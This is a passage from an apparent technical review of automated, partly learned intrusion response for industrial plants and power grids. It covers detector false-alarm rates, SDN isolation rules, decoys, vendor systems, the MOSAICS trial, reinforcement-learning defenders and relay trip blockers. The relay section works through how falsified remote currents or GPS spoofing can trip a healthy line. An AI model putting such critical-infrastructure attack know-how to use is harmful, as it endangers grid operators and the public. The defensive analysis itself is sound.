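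$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{specificity}},$$

where precision is the share of alarms that are real and specificity is the share of normal packets that the detector accepts. Anything short of 1 must therefore come from false alarms. If the test data contained equal numbers of normal and malicious packets, 0.998 would mean about one false alarm per 500 normal packets. For a workstation that sends one packet a second, that would be about 170 false alarms a day.

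The next stage makes these false alarms more serious because all six of the random forest's categories are attacks. A false alarm therefore always receives an attack label, and if that label is "flood", the firewall rule could cut off a healthy workstation. Adding a seventh category for normal traffic seems an obvious improvement. The random forest also mislabelled about 3% of the data from outside its training set.

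Because the detector reads only headers, it works with many protocols and even with encrypted messages, but it can't inspect the commands themselves. If an attacker takes over the operator's workstation and sends one dangerous set point in a packet of the usual size at the usual time, the detector has little evidence of an attack. A flooding tool can also forge sender addresses, so an attacker may be able to choose which machine the PLC blocks.

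Very high scores are common in this field. *Machine Learning Detects and Prevents Grid Cyberattacks* (James, 2025) describes a power-grid design in which a learned detector isolated malicious addresses within milliseconds in simulated traffic. Two other models in the paper had perfect scores on a single dataset, to which the researchers had added synthetic samples because attacks were rare. Such a score gives little indication of how often the detector would isolate a healthy device over a year of ordinary operation.

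### Rewriting the network's forwarding rules

A blocker inside a PLC protects only that PLC, but software-defined networking makes it possible to respond anywhere in the plant. In an ordinary network, each switch determines independently where to send packets. In a software-defined network, a central controller monitors the whole network and sends forwarding rules to the switches. A detector connected to that controller can isolate any device in the plant by adding one rule, without sitting in the path of the traffic.

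In 2019, Patzer, Meshram and Heß proposed limits on this power in *Automated Incident Response for Industrial Control Systems Leveraging Software-defined Networking*. Their system looks up each alert in a playbook, a list of responses that engineers prepared beforehand. In their example, if a switch seems to be taking part in a denial-of-service attack, the system messages the staff and either isolates the switch, if the alert is high-priority, or monitors it, if the alert is low-priority.

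Before it acts, the system checks the response against a set of rules that use three labels. A connection or device is functionally critical if the plant needs it for control or safety. A connection is time-critical if its messages must arrive within a set time, and redundant if it must always have more than one physically separate path. The rules are:

- The system may block a connection only if it is not functionally critical.
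- It may isolate a device only if neither the device nor any of its connections is functionally critical.
- It may isolate a switch only if every functionally critical connection through it can take another path, every time-critical connection will still meet its time limit, and every redundant connection will still have separate paths.

The rule for isolating a device $h$ with connections $L_h$ can be written as

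$$\text{isolate}(h) \;\text{allowed} \iff \neg\,\text{crit}(h) \;\wedge\; \forall\, \ell \in L_h:\; \neg\,\text{crit}(\ell).$$

These rules form a fixed interlock between the detector and the switch, like the one the water tank needed. They are especially useful with a learned detector because they hold no matter how wrong the detector is. The framework accepts alerts from any detector or from a person, and the logic that decides whether to act is not learned.

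A learned detector could still influence the response through the priority of its alerts. If the detector's confidence score set that priority, a mistaken alert with a high score could cause the system to isolate a switch that it would otherwise only have monitored.

The labels also don't reflect how hazards change with the state of the process. The tank's level sensor is critical while the inlet valve is open and much less so when it is closed. Since the label doesn't change when the valve opens or closes, a cautious engineer would mark the sensor's connection as critical. If engineers label the whole plant this way, the system can isolate spare workstations and printers but not the devices an attacker would most like to control.

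As a compromise, Patzer and colleagues propose cutting a suspect device off from everything except its critical connection. This stops the attacker from spreading to other machines through the network, but not from sending false commands over the connection that stays open, so it works best when the device at the other end can check what it receives.

The researchers tested a prototype on an emulated network. When it isolated a switch, traffic between two computers moved to a path with one more hop. The delay rose slightly, and the bandwidth dipped briefly about three seconds later. The prototype could not calculate whether a new path would meet a time limit, so the test did not cover the condition that matters most for real-time control. The published rules also omit combinations, such as a connection that is both time-critical and redundant, and if the rules forbid an action, the prototype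 can't select an alternative.

Undoing a response is easier here than on the reactor, where recovery after a long attack could take weeks. The emergency forwarding rules take priority over the ordinary ones but don't replace them, so deleting the emergency rules immediately restores the old network. A person or program still has to decide when it is safe to delete them.

### Substitute devices and decoys

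The same technique can replace a device as well as isolate it. Piedrahita, Gaur and colleagues built a prototype that responds automatically to attacks on sensors and controllers (*Virtual incident response functions in control systems*, 2018). Salazar and Cardenas explain how it works in *Enhancing the Resiliency of Cyber-Physical Systems with Software-Defined Networks* (2019). The prototype monitors a simulated plant with a detector that is based on the physics of the process rather than learned. When the detector raises an alarm, the network removes the compromised device and redirects its traffic to a virtual sensor or a backup controller.

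When the device is a sensor, this resembles replacing the readings on the chemical reactor, except that the network makes the change. The virtual sensor can drift from the real process in the same way. A backup controller avoids that problem as long as its sensors are sound.

Salazar and Cardenas then used the network to deceive the attacker. They simulated a water purification plant with three PLCs and built a decoy copy beside it. After an alarm, the network sends the attacker's traffic to the decoy, where fake devices answer as the real ones would. The researchers assumed that the attack would be detected and studied only the switch to the decoy.

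The researchers repeated the switch to the decoy 100 times. At first, the attacker lost contact for about 25 seconds on average, because the packets still carried the real device's hardware address and the decoy had a different one. The researchers then added rules that rewrite the addresses on the way in and out, and after that the attacker lost at most one packet.

For a decoy, a 25-second gap matters mainly because it could make the attacker suspicious. If a network used the same faulty rules to switch a controller to a backup sensor, the controller would have no reading for 25 seconds. Homaei and colleagues say a pump can run dry or a pipe can burst in about a minute, and the gap would take up a large part of that time. The fault is simple to fix, but it shows that a correct decision to reroute can still cause harm if the forwarding rules are incomplete.

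A decoy also makes a false alarm harder to notice. An engineer who is wrongly cut off from the network sees an error and calls someone, but one who is moved to a convincing decoy sees a plant that seems to respond to commands the real plant never receives. The more convincing the decoy, the longer this could go unnoticed. A detector that raises more than a few false alarms therefore probably should not move operators' workstations to a decoy, even where it is allowed to block a stranger's laptop.

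*Software-Defined Networking approaches for intrusion response in Industrial Control Systems* (2023) surveys proposals of this kind and sorts them by response strategy and type of network. In the designs above, engineers choose the responses in advance, but some newer systems learn which action to take.

### Darktrace and Siemens

Darktrace, a British cybersecurity company, sells software that learns how each device usually behaves and looks for deviations. According to its *RESPOND/OT Product Brief*, the industrial version can cut individual connections, isolate whole devices or act through firewalls and other security tools. The brief gives no measurements.

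Darktrace describes two modes on its general product page. In Human Confirmation mode, the software acts only after a person approves, and in fully autonomous mode it acts without approval. Customers can restrict autonomous action to certain times, devices or events. For example, they could let the software block a visitor's laptop at night but never act on a PLC. The company says many organizations start with Human Confirmation and switch to autonomous mode within weeks. The page covers all of its customers, however, and industrial ones may be slower to switch.

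Darktrace promotes autonomous mode for its speed. Its *To Be XOR Not to Be* describes an attack on a non-industrial network where the software was in Human Confirmation mode. Staff took a few hours after the first breach to quarantine the infected device, probably because they had not started work yet. Darktrace claims that autonomous mode would have prevented the attack entirely. The delay is believable and quite typical of night-time incidents. But a company has good reason to publicize cases in which faster action would have helped, and its marketing is unlikely to mention customers whose software blocked something harmless.

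Darktrace's *Minimizing the REvil impact delivered via Kaseya servers* describes another case from an ordinary network, in which the software first limited a laptop with ransomware to its normal connections for five minutes and then quarantined it. The five-minute limit is sensible because ordinary work can continue. In a plant, however, some important connections are unusual. An engineer who connects to a PLC for the first time in a year because a valve has jammed may look very much like an intruder. A rule that allows only normal behaviour would block the engineer for five minutes, and that delay could matter.

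It is hard to tell how many plants let the software act without approval. *Darktrace Announces PREVENT/OT to Pre-Empt Cyber Attacks* (2023), a company announcement in CIO World Asia, says hundreds of critical infrastructure companies use Darktrace's industrial detection and response products. That number doesn't distinguish between customers who only receive alarms, those who approve each action and those who let the software act alone.

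Siemens sells SIBERprotect, a system that also acts on the machines themselves. Cantrell (2021) describes it in *Cyber-Physical Protection Platforms Safeguard Critical Operations*, an article written for Siemens. The system takes alerts from separate commercial detectors, which may or may not be learned, and passes them to a dedicated response PLC. Within a second of a detection, it sounds an alarm and quarantines the affected production cell by changing a firewall rule. It can also cut the power to network hubs that connect older equipment, and signal machines to enter a protected state. A site's security officers can start these actions by hand if the owner does not want them automated.

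Engineers choose each machine's protected state in advance, and it can be something other than "off". If two of a bottling plant's five lines were compromised, the system could stop those two and leave the other three running. At a power station, it could put the circuit breakers in local mode, so that malware can't operate them over the network but staff can still use the front panels. At a waterworks, it could lock a chemical pump at its last acceptable dose.

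Putting isolated equipment into a preset state is better than just disconnecting it, because someone has considered what the machine should do next. But that state can become wrong when conditions change. If a pump keeps adding a chemical at the same rate while the flow of water halves, the concentration doubles. The preset state therefore needs a time limit or a separate check on the water.

Cantrell claims that SIBERprotect could reduce the work of recovering from an attack by up to 99.6%. The figure is based on a factory that needed an estimated 2,000 hours to recover from the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. An expert later judged that, with SIBERprotect in place, the attack would either have failed or have reached only two servers, which would take eight hours to rebuild. The reduction was not measured. The estimate is for a real attack by known malware and does not cover how much production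 the system would stop because of false alarms.

There appears to be no public record of wrong actions by either company's system in industrial plants. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how many healthy devices the systems isolate each year or how long those devices stay isolated, and they can't tell whether any process left its safe limits as a result. The lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety, because plants rarely publicize them and an unknown number of customers may never have turned on autonomous mode.

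### The MOSAICS trial

The US military has tested a related system, More Situational Awareness for Industrial Control Systems (MOSAICS), at one of its own sites. MOSAICS began as a Navy research project in 2018. It combines commercial tools to detect, respond to and recover from attacks on the equipment that supplies bases with power and water. Its detectors may be learned or rule-based, depending on the tools a site chooses.

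Descriptions of MOSAICS differ on how much it does by itself. The Department of Defense (2019) says in an information sheet that it lets defenders respond "semi-autonomously", and Hall (2023) calls it "semi-automated" in *R&D 100 winner of the day*. Johns Hopkins APL, which led the work, calls it "automated" in *More Situational Awareness for Industrial Control Systems (MOSAICS)*. The prefix "semi-" suggests that a person approves at least some of the actions, but it doesn't settle whether isolating a device is one of them.

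A briefing published by IACD (2018), a US initiative on automating cyber defence, describes a plan for a trial with real control hardware in California, a test in San Antonio combining a live network with a simulated one, and a final assessment with operational users under mission conditions.

The final assessment of MOSAICS took place in August 2021 at a naval facilities command in California. GovCIO Media's *Navy Pioneers OT Cybersecurity with New Prototype* reports that the system monitored a network of 3,000 nodes and identified every attack on a simulated control station, with fewer than 1% false positives. This is stronger evidence than a vendor's estimate because the system ran on a large network at a working site, but it is not fully independent because the Navy led the project and hosted the assessment.

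The false-positive figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. If fewer than 1% of alarms were false, operators could trust nearly all of them. If the system wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of healthy devices each time it checked them, and it checked all 3,000 nodes once a day, it could flag up to 30 healthy devices a day. That might be acceptable if a person reviewed each alarm, but not if the system isolated the devices automatically.

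Both reported results concern detection. They don't show how quickly the system responded, whether it chose the right action or how the equipment behaved afterwards. Assessing whether the system should have authority to act would require those measurements, as well as long attack-free runs like those on the simulated reactor.

Ghiringhelli (2025) reports in *Eye on the Grid* that the Department of Defense could soon include MOSAICS in its building code, which would give engineers detailed requirements for protecting control systems in military facilities. If those requirements cover automatic isolation, the department should first test the responses on a healthy network, because any mistake in the code would affect many sites.

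## A reinforcement-learning defender for a simulated industrial network

Preset responses work well when an alarm points to one device with an obvious remedy. But an intruder who spends months moving through a plant's network may set off ambiguous alarms on dozens of computers, and engineers can't write a rule for every combination. Some researchers have therefore built systems that learn which response to choose, usually by reinforcement learning.

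In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action in some environment, receives a number called the reward, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training gradually adjusts the program's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The early actions are close to random, so researchers train these programs in simulators and not on working plants.

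### The network and the attacker

In *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems*, Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021) trained a defender this way on a simulated plant network. The network's upper level has 25 workstations and three servers, and its lower level has five operator stations and 50 PLCs. Each step represents an hour, and a run can cover 5,000 hours, or almost seven months. *Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Control Network Cyber Security Orchestration* (Mern, Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes a slightly different version of the same simulator.

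The attacker starts with control of one upper-level workstation and follows a fixed plan with random timing. It takes over more computers, studies the process using a server that stores plant records, and then looks for PLCs. Studying the records alone takes about 540 hours. In some runs the attacker aims to disrupt the process and strikes after finding 25 PLCs. In others it aims to destroy equipment, which requires only 15 PLCs, but it must first overwrite their firmware. The final strike takes hours, so the defender has to find the attacker during the months of preparation.

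The alerts make this difficult. Taking over a computer triggers an alert with a base probability of only 5%, and studying the plant records triggers none. Destroying equipment always triggers one, but too late to prevent the damage. The simulated intrusion detector also raises false alerts at three levels of severity, with hourly probabilities of 5%, 0.5% and 0.25%. If those rates apply to the network as a whole, there is a false alert about every 17 hours. The researchers set all these probabilities, so the intrusion detector is not learned.

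### Choosing among 329 actions

The defender can investigate a computer before acting on it. A basic scan has a 3% chance of finding malware that is present. A human analyst has a 50% chance but needs eight hours, and the chance halves if the attacker has cleaned up. The defender can also reboot a computer, reset its passwords, reinstall its software or move it to a quarantine network, and it can reset or replace a PLC. The milder remedies sometimes fail. For example, a reboot does not remove malware that the attacker has set up to survive one.

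There are seven possible actions for each workstation and operator station, six for each server and two for each PLC. With the option of doing nothing, that makes 329. The defender chooses among them in three steps:

1. A statistical filter combines the alerts and scan results into probabilities that the attacker has compromised each computer in various ways. Mern and colleagues fitted it to 1,000 simulated attacks against a defender that acted at random.
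2. A neural network reads these probabilities and the state of every PLC. It uses attention, a mechanism that weighs information from the other computers when it assesses each one, so a weak sign of trouble on one workstation can count for more if its neighbours also look suspicious.
3. The network estimates the future reward of every action, and the defender takes the action with the highest estimate.

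All the workstations share one set of weights, so the neural network doesn't have to grow with the plant. In the companion paper by Mern and colleagues, this design kept every PLC running, whereas a conventional neural network with almost twice as many parameters did not. Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues later found in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) that attention-based defenders also worked well on networks of sizes they had not trained on. That would be useful in a plant that keeps adding devices, although the test used a general network simulator.

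### The trade-offs inside the reward

The reward at each step is the sum of three terms:

$$r = \underbrace{1 - 0.05\,n_{\text{disrupted}} - 0.1\,n_{\text{destroyed}}}_{\text{PLC term}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.1\Bigl(1 - \sum_a \text{cost}(a)\Bigr)}_{\text{IT term}} \;+\; r_{\text{term}}.$$

The PLC term falls with every PLC the attacker has disrupted or destroyed. The IT term falls with every action the defender completes, because actions interrupt people's work. The terminal term is a single bonus of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 2,000 points, for reaching the end of the run. It prevents a healthy network from appearing less valuable just because the simulation is about to stop.

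Experts supplied the penalties for the defender's actions, which are 0.01 for rebooting a workstation, 0.05 for reinstalling its software and 0.02 for resetting a PLC. One paper describes them as network and security experts and the other as a small group of cybersecurity researchers. Neither paper mentions operators or process engineers, who would know what a PLC reset does to a running process.

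After the weighting of 0.1, a workstation reboot loses the defender 0.001 points, while one disrupted PLC loses it 0.05 points an hour. The defender should therefore accept up to 50 reboots to prevent one hour of disruption to one PLC. In the companion paper the figure is four, because its formula multiplies the PLC and IT terms instead of adding them and doesn't scale down the penalties for actions. Two versions of the same simulator therefore differ more than twelvefold on a tradeoff that a plant manager would expect to decide. Mern and colleagues explain that a weight below 1 gives priority to the PLCs, but they give no reason for choosing 0.1.

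Other values are just as debatable. Replacing a destroyed PLC costs less than reinstalling a workstation's software. Every PLC counts the same, whether it controls a spare conveyor or a reactor's cooling, and no term represents an injury.

An invented example shows how sensitive the best action is to these penalties. Suppose an alert comes from a workstation, and there is a 15% chance that an intruder controls it. If an intruder does and the defender waits, the defender loses 20 points for the damage. Isolating the workstation prevents the damage, but the defender loses 4 points whether or not the alert was right.

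| Cost of isolating | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of isolating | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 × 20 = 3 | 4 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.15 × 20 = 3 | 2 | Isolate |

Halving the penalty for isolating a workstation lowers the probability of compromise at which isolation becomes worthwhile from 20% to 10%. If the plant has 100 alerts a year that each carry about a 15% probability of compromise, the defender goes from isolating no workstations to isolating 100, about 85 of them healthy. The plant and the detector are unchanged, and the trained network contains no explicit record of the new threshold.

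Mern and colleagues list no penalty for quarantine, the simulator's version of isolation. If quarantine carries none, the reward gives the defender no reason to leave a suspect workstation connected.

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) criticise detailed rewards for setting "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" between network states and actions. They trained defenders on simulated networks of 2 to 50 computers with much simpler rewards, such as one point when no computer is compromised and minus one when all are. On average, attackers held 2.0 computers against these defenders and 6.2 against defenders trained with a conventional list of penalties.

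On a more realistic office network, the simple rewards did less well on the measures that matter most to a plant. The best of them slightly reduced the average number of compromised computers, from 1.41 to 1.29. But the attacker disrupted the operational server, its final target, 0.28 times per run instead of 0.03, and in the worst 5% of runs it held 3.11 computers instead of 2.02. Simple rewards remove the arbitrary weights, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes earn or lose points, and in a plant those would have to include unnecessary shutdowns.

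### The comparison with a playbook

Mern and colleagues compared their defender with three others, testing each over 100 simulated attacks. The first follows a playbook, responding to each alert with a fixed sequence of scans and remedies. The second uses expert rules to choose actions from the filter's probabilities, and the third acts at random.

| Defender | PLCs offline at the end | Disruption cost per hour | Average number of computers compromised |
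|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Playbook | 0.0 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Expert rules | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The learned defender caused nearly 30% less disruption than the playbook and left slightly fewer computers under the attacker's control. Its perfect score on PLCs is less impressive because the random defender had one too. Constant random scans, reboots and reinstallations were apparently enough to keep this slow attacker from ever being ready to attack.

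Even the lowest disruption cost, 0.15 an hour, is high. Using the listed value for each action, it equals 15 basic scans or three software reinstallations every hour for months, on a network with 33 computers. Scans may account for most of it, but the published results don't break the total down by action. If quarantine is assigned a value of zero, the figure doesn't include isolation.

The researchers then changed the attacker without retraining the defender. In one test, the attacker needed to hold one extra computer instead of three before moving on, and struck after finding 5 PLCs instead of 15, or 10 instead of 25. The learned defender still lost no PLCs, while the playbook lost 0.45 on average. In another test, the attacker became better at removing traces, so scans of a compromised computer succeeded less often. Both defenders eventually began to fail as the attacker improved, but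 the playbook failed earlier and more sharply.

This is good evidence that a learned policy can cope with moderate changes, which people often worry learned components can't do. But the playbook was a fairly weak baseline. It responded to single alerts and had only three triggers, because Mern and colleagues considered it infeasible to write playbooks for every situation. Engineers might have closed some of the gap by combining alerts from several computers.

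### What the simulator leaves out

The simulator contains no physical process. It models whether a PLC is working, disrupted or destroyed, but not the temperature, pressure or level that the PLC controls. Resetting a PLC therefore carries the same penalty whether it is running an idle pump or holding a reactor below its pressure limit. In a real plant, the reset could cause the accident that the defender is meant to prevent. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, warns that aggressive isolation or automated shutdown in OT can halt production, damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. The simulator could not model the defender's actions causing any of these outcomes, so the defender's training could discourage them only through the fixed penalties.

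The hourly step is also too long for processes that can become unsafe within minutes, like the water testbed of Urbina and colleagues. The defender always receives accurate information about which PLCs are disrupted, although a real attacker can falsify it.

The attacker doesn't adapt to the defender either. A real attacker might forge alerts to provoke resets, or take over the computer on which the defender runs. The companion paper by Mern and colleagues recommends studying both attacks, adding a real process, and linking the reward to that process's efficiency. The defender would operate most of the time with no attack under way, but every run starts with a compromised workstation, so the published results can't show how often it would interrupt a healthy plant.

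### EAIRS, a combination of rules and learning

EAIRS, a system from the University of Málaga, responds to alerts from an existing intrusion detector, which sends them when a device's processor use, memory use or network traffic departs from normal. If a written rule covers the situation, EAIRS applies the response it specifies. Otherwise, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the response. In *Dispatching advanced and adaptive intrusion responses for IIoT-based systems*, Elicha and Lopez tested EAIRS on a physical testbed that imitates a power-generation site, with industrial PLCs, sensors and control software.

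Both parts have the same five options:

- do nothing;
- restrict outgoing traffic to known destinations;
- restrict traffic in both directions;
- block password logins and freeze current sessions;
- stop every program that is not on an approved list.

EAIRS also passes a decision from the rules to the learned part when a response's reputation drops below a threshold. The reputation starts at 100 and falls if the device raises another alert soon after the response. The handover stops the rules from repeating a remedy that fails, but the learned part then takes over when the situation is already going badly.

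When no new alert follows action $j$, the reward is

$$r = \theta\,(1 - c_j),$$

where $c_j$ is the action's cost and $\theta$ is the importance of the device. If another alert does follow, the reward falls according to how abnormal the device still is. Multiplying by $\theta$ seems to make the system more careful with important devices, but it scales the benefit and the cost equally, so it doesn't change which action is best for a given device. To make EAIRS more reluctant to stop programs on a critical PLC, the designers would have to raise $c_j$ for that PLC alone.

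The formula also counts the absence of an alert as a success, even though the detector can miss attacks. In the tests, the detector missed brief network scans and an intruder who was searching through files after logging in with valid credentials. In both cases, the learned part would have received the full reward for doing nothing.

EAIRS responded to password guessing in about four minutes on average and to a malware download in about 0.8 minutes. When an intruder copied data out and kept undoing the firewall changes, the system moved to stronger responses, and the device recovered after about seven minutes. EAIRS was tested on real devices against an opponent who fought back, unlike the simulated defender of Mern and colleagues. But Elicha and Lopez do not separate the responses that came from rules from those the network chose, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed. They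 judge recovery by the computer's activity and do not report effects on the power process. They also report no false-alarm test, although the approved list could easily omit a program that engineers rarely use.

Elicha and Lopez also describe a responder by Bashendy, Tantawy and Erradi (2024) that includes physics. It protects a simulated chemical reactor, receives the temperature as well as the alerts, and earns a reward based on production and on how close the reactor is to a hazardous state. It did 59.5% better than a rule-based system. Including physics fixes the most serious omission in the earlier simulator, but the reward still lets higher production offset greater danger.

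### Industrial work in 2026

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, use a more realistic network than Mern and colleagues did. Their system has two water tanks, two PLCs and three supervisory computers, all running as software that exchanges real network packets. Every 30 seconds the defender counts the packets on different parts of the network, estimates how far an intruder has got and decides whether to reset something. The defender trained in a fast simulation based on 14 days of recorded traffic.

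The best version performed nearly as well against three types of attacker as a defender that could see everything the attacker did. It did somewhat worse on the emulated network than in the simulation, as the researchers expected. The gap would probably be wider in a working plant, because every reset in the model takes effect immediately.

The reward again weighs disruption against resets in a debatable way. The defender loses 10 points for each 30-second step that a process is corrupted and 3 points for resetting it, so a reset is penalised as much as nine seconds of corruption. An hour of corruption is penalised as much as 400 resets, compared with 25 PLC resets for an hour of disruption in the main simulator of Mern and colleagues. Nine seconds may be about right for a small pump that restarts at once, but it is wrong by a factor of thousands for a furnace that needs a day to reheat.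 Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints on an industrial testbed.

No amount of expected benefit could outweigh a constraint, whereas enough of it can outweigh a penalty. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in physical control systems, argues that limiting the size of a model's errors matters more than improving its average behaviour, since physical damage may be irreversible. The argument also applies to the defenders above. Their training maximises an average, so many small reductions in disruption can outweigh a rare disaster.

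*Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) applies a check of this kind to a language model. The language model proposes a response to an attack on a water treatment plant, and a second model, trained to predict time series, estimates how the response would affect the process. The system rejects proposals that the second model predicts to be unsafe. On recorded data from a water testbed, it prevented five breaches, or 33.3%, compared with 26.7% and 13.3% for two conventional neural networks. Those percentages imply 15 attack scenarios, so the system prevented one more breach than the better network and failed to prevent ten. It carried out no physically invalid actions. But because the test used recordings, the result depends on how well a model predicts the plant's behavior under attack.

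Other language-model responders are less relevant to industrial plants. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) and *Incident response planning using a lightweight large language model with reduced hallucination* report recovery times up to 23% and 22% shorter than those of leading general models, but they used records of past incidents and controlled no equipment. In Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations*, Kim Hammar, who worked on the lightweight model, calls completely autonomous response in the next few years "unrealistic" because networks, attacks and regulations differ so much.

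## Learned detectors that order or block trips in power-grid protection

A short circuit in a power grid can do serious damage before an operator has read the alarm, so a device called a protective relay disconnects the faulty equipment automatically. The relay measures the current, and often the voltage, at one point in the grid and orders a circuit breaker to open (trip) when the measurements indicate a fault. Conventional relays follow rules that engineers wrote. Researchers have proposed some learned detectors that would block a relay's trip when the fault appears to be fake, and others that would replace the rules and order the trip themselves.

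### How false measurements trip a healthy line

The line current differential relay relies on Kirchhoff's current law, which implies that current entering a healthy line at one end must leave at the other. *Unmasking Covert Intrusions* (2024) describes two of these relays on each line, one near each end. They exchange GPS-time-stamped current measurements, often over microwave or radio links. If both relays count current flowing into the line as positive, the local current $I_1$ and the remote current $I_2$ sum to about zero. A short circuit on the line gives the current another way out, so the sum is no longer zero.

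Saber, Refae and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based Supervisory Measurement Integrity Validation Layer for Cyber-Resilient AC/DC Protection*, set out the rule for alternating current (AC). The relay calculates a differential current and a restraining current,

$$I_d = \lVert I_1 + I_2 \rVert, \qquad I_r = \lVert I_1 \rVert + \lVert I_2 \rVert,$$

and trips when $I_d$ reaches a threshold that rises with $I_r$. With their settings, the threshold is $0.05 + 0.2\,I_r$ kiloamperes (kA) as long as $I_r$ is no more than 0.585 kA.

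Suppose a healthy line carries 0.2 kA. Then $I_d$ is zero, $I_r$ is 0.4 kA and the threshold is 0.13 kA, so the relay does not trip. If an attacker flips the sign of the remote measurement, $I_d$ rises to 0.4 kA and the relay trips the line. A smaller falsification, reporting 1.9 times the true remote current, also trips the line because it raises $I_d$ to 0.18 kA, above the threshold of about 0.17 kA.

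An attacker doesn't need to reach the breaker, because the relay's remote measurement crosses a network where an intruder can alter it. The local measurement arrives over a short copper wire, which researchers in this field generally treat as safe. An intruder can also spoof the GPS signal, so that the relay compares currents from different moments. Transformer differential relays compare the two sides of a transformer in a similar way and have the same weakness. The problem extends beyond differential relays. In *Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* (2026), falsified measurements made a laboratory distance relay trip without raising an alarm.

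A wrong trip can also keep a transformer out of service for a long time. Jahromi, Jahromi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cybersecurity Enhancement of Transformer Differential Protection Using Machine Learning* that operators can't switch a tripped transformer back on until they have thoroughly investigated why it tripped.

### Confirming the fault before the trip

One of the earlier remedies, presented in *Development of a Cyber-Resilient Line Current Differential Relay* (Ameli, Hooshyar and El-Saadany, 2019), uses a detailed model of the line instead of a learned detector. When the relay detects a fault, it pauses and uses the model and the remote current to calculate how the voltage at its own end should have changed. If the measured change is different, the remote current must be false, and the relay blocks the trip. An engineer can check every step, but somebody has to supply the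 line model and a simplified equivalent of the rest of the grid.

Two years later, *A Learning-Based Framework for Detecting Cyber-Attacks against Line Current Differential Relays* (Ameli, Ayad and colleagues, 2021) put a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, in the same position. The network receives features calculated from the relay's measurements, and the relay trips only if the network confirms a fault. In simulations of a standard 39-bus test grid, the researchers found that the network detected attacks accurately regardless of the grid's operating point and configuration.

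The detector in this position has a veto. It can't start a trip, but the relay can't complete one without it.

Later designs differ mainly in which measurements they use. The detector in *Anomaly-Based Detection of Cyberattacks on Line Current Differential Relays* (2022) uses only the local currents, so an attacker who controls the remote measurements can't change its inputs. It runs an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that measures how easily random splits of the data separate one case from the rest. *A Deep Learning-Based Cyberattack Detection Method for Transmission Line Differential Relays* (Elgamal, Eladl and colleagues, 2025) also uses only local measurements. A deep neural network classifies the state of the line, and written rules then identify the type of attack. The method was nearly 100% accurate, and 99.37% accurate with the worst measurement noise tested.

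Local measurements have a blind spot, however. Abdelsamie, in *Developing Cyber-Immune Line Current Differential Relays*, a 2024 doctoral thesis, distinguishes three attacks:

- A direct false-tripping attack trips a line while the grid is healthy.
- A sympathetic-tripping attack waits for a fault on a neighbouring line and then trips a healthy one.
- A fault-masking attack hides a real fault, so that the relay doesn't trip.

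During a sympathetic-tripping attack, the nearby fault also disturbs the local currents, so they don't reliably show whether the protected line is healthy. A veto doesn't help against fault masking, because the relay never issues a trip. To detect masked faults, Abdelsamie uses a physical model of the line to find mismatches between its two ends while the relay is inactive, and a neural network then confirms that the fault is on the protected line. *Cyber-Immune Line Current Differential Relays* (2024) covers all three attacks with one scheme. The thesis reports accuracies between 97.13% and 100% for its four schemes.

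*A Two-Stage Framework for Fault and Cyber Attack Detection* (Islam, Ha and colleagues, 2025) combines two models. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, flags anything unusual, and a random forest then classifies it as a fault or a particular attack. The autoencoder doesn't need attack data, but it flags both short circuits and falsified current readings as unusual. The choice between tripping and blocking therefore depends entirely on the random forest, which does need examples of attacks.

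### The newest trip blockers

The 2026 design by Saber and colleagues protects microgrids, small grids that can run on their own. Much of a microgrid's power comes through inverters, electronic converters that limit their own current. In the simulated microgrid, no inverter could supply more than 1.5 times its normal current during a fault, so a short circuit did not produce the large surge seen on a transmission line. Methods that depend on that surge did worse than the new design. On the AC relay, the new design was 98.9% accurate, compared with 92.79% for the learned method of Ameli and colleagues and 89.47% for the Isolation Forest method.

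The new detector is a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in order and retains information from earlier ones. It receives the raw current waveforms from both ends of the line over the 10 milliseconds around the moment the relay detects a fault. The researchers simulated 1,000 faults and 1,000 attacks for one AC relay, and 600 of each for a direct-current (DC) relay. They trained a separate network for each relay on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

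One trip blocker for power transformers uses a language model. In *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays*, Saber, Jafari and colleagues (2026) convert 20 milliseconds of current measurements into text, with a label for each phase and each side of the transformer. DistilBERT, a language model small enough to run inside a substation, classifies the text as a fault or an attack. The researchers fine-tuned it on 80% of about 50,000 simulated samples.

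| Relay and detector | Needed trips blocked | Attacks missed | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC line, recurrent network | 0.5% | 1.7% | about 1.2 ms |
| DC line, recurrent network | 0% | 0.83% | not reported |
| Transformer, DistilBERT | 0% | 2.38% | 5.39 ms on average |

The results for the two line relays come from small tests. The AC detector was tested on 200 faults, a fifth of the 1,000, so the 0.5% of needed trips it blocked is a single fault. The true rate could be as high as 2.4% at 95% confidence. The DC detector's perfect score on 120 faults is compatible with a true rate of 2.5%. In a much larger second experiment, one network protected all 32 AC relays in the microgrid and was at least 99.67% accurate on every line. That figure combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many were blocked trips.

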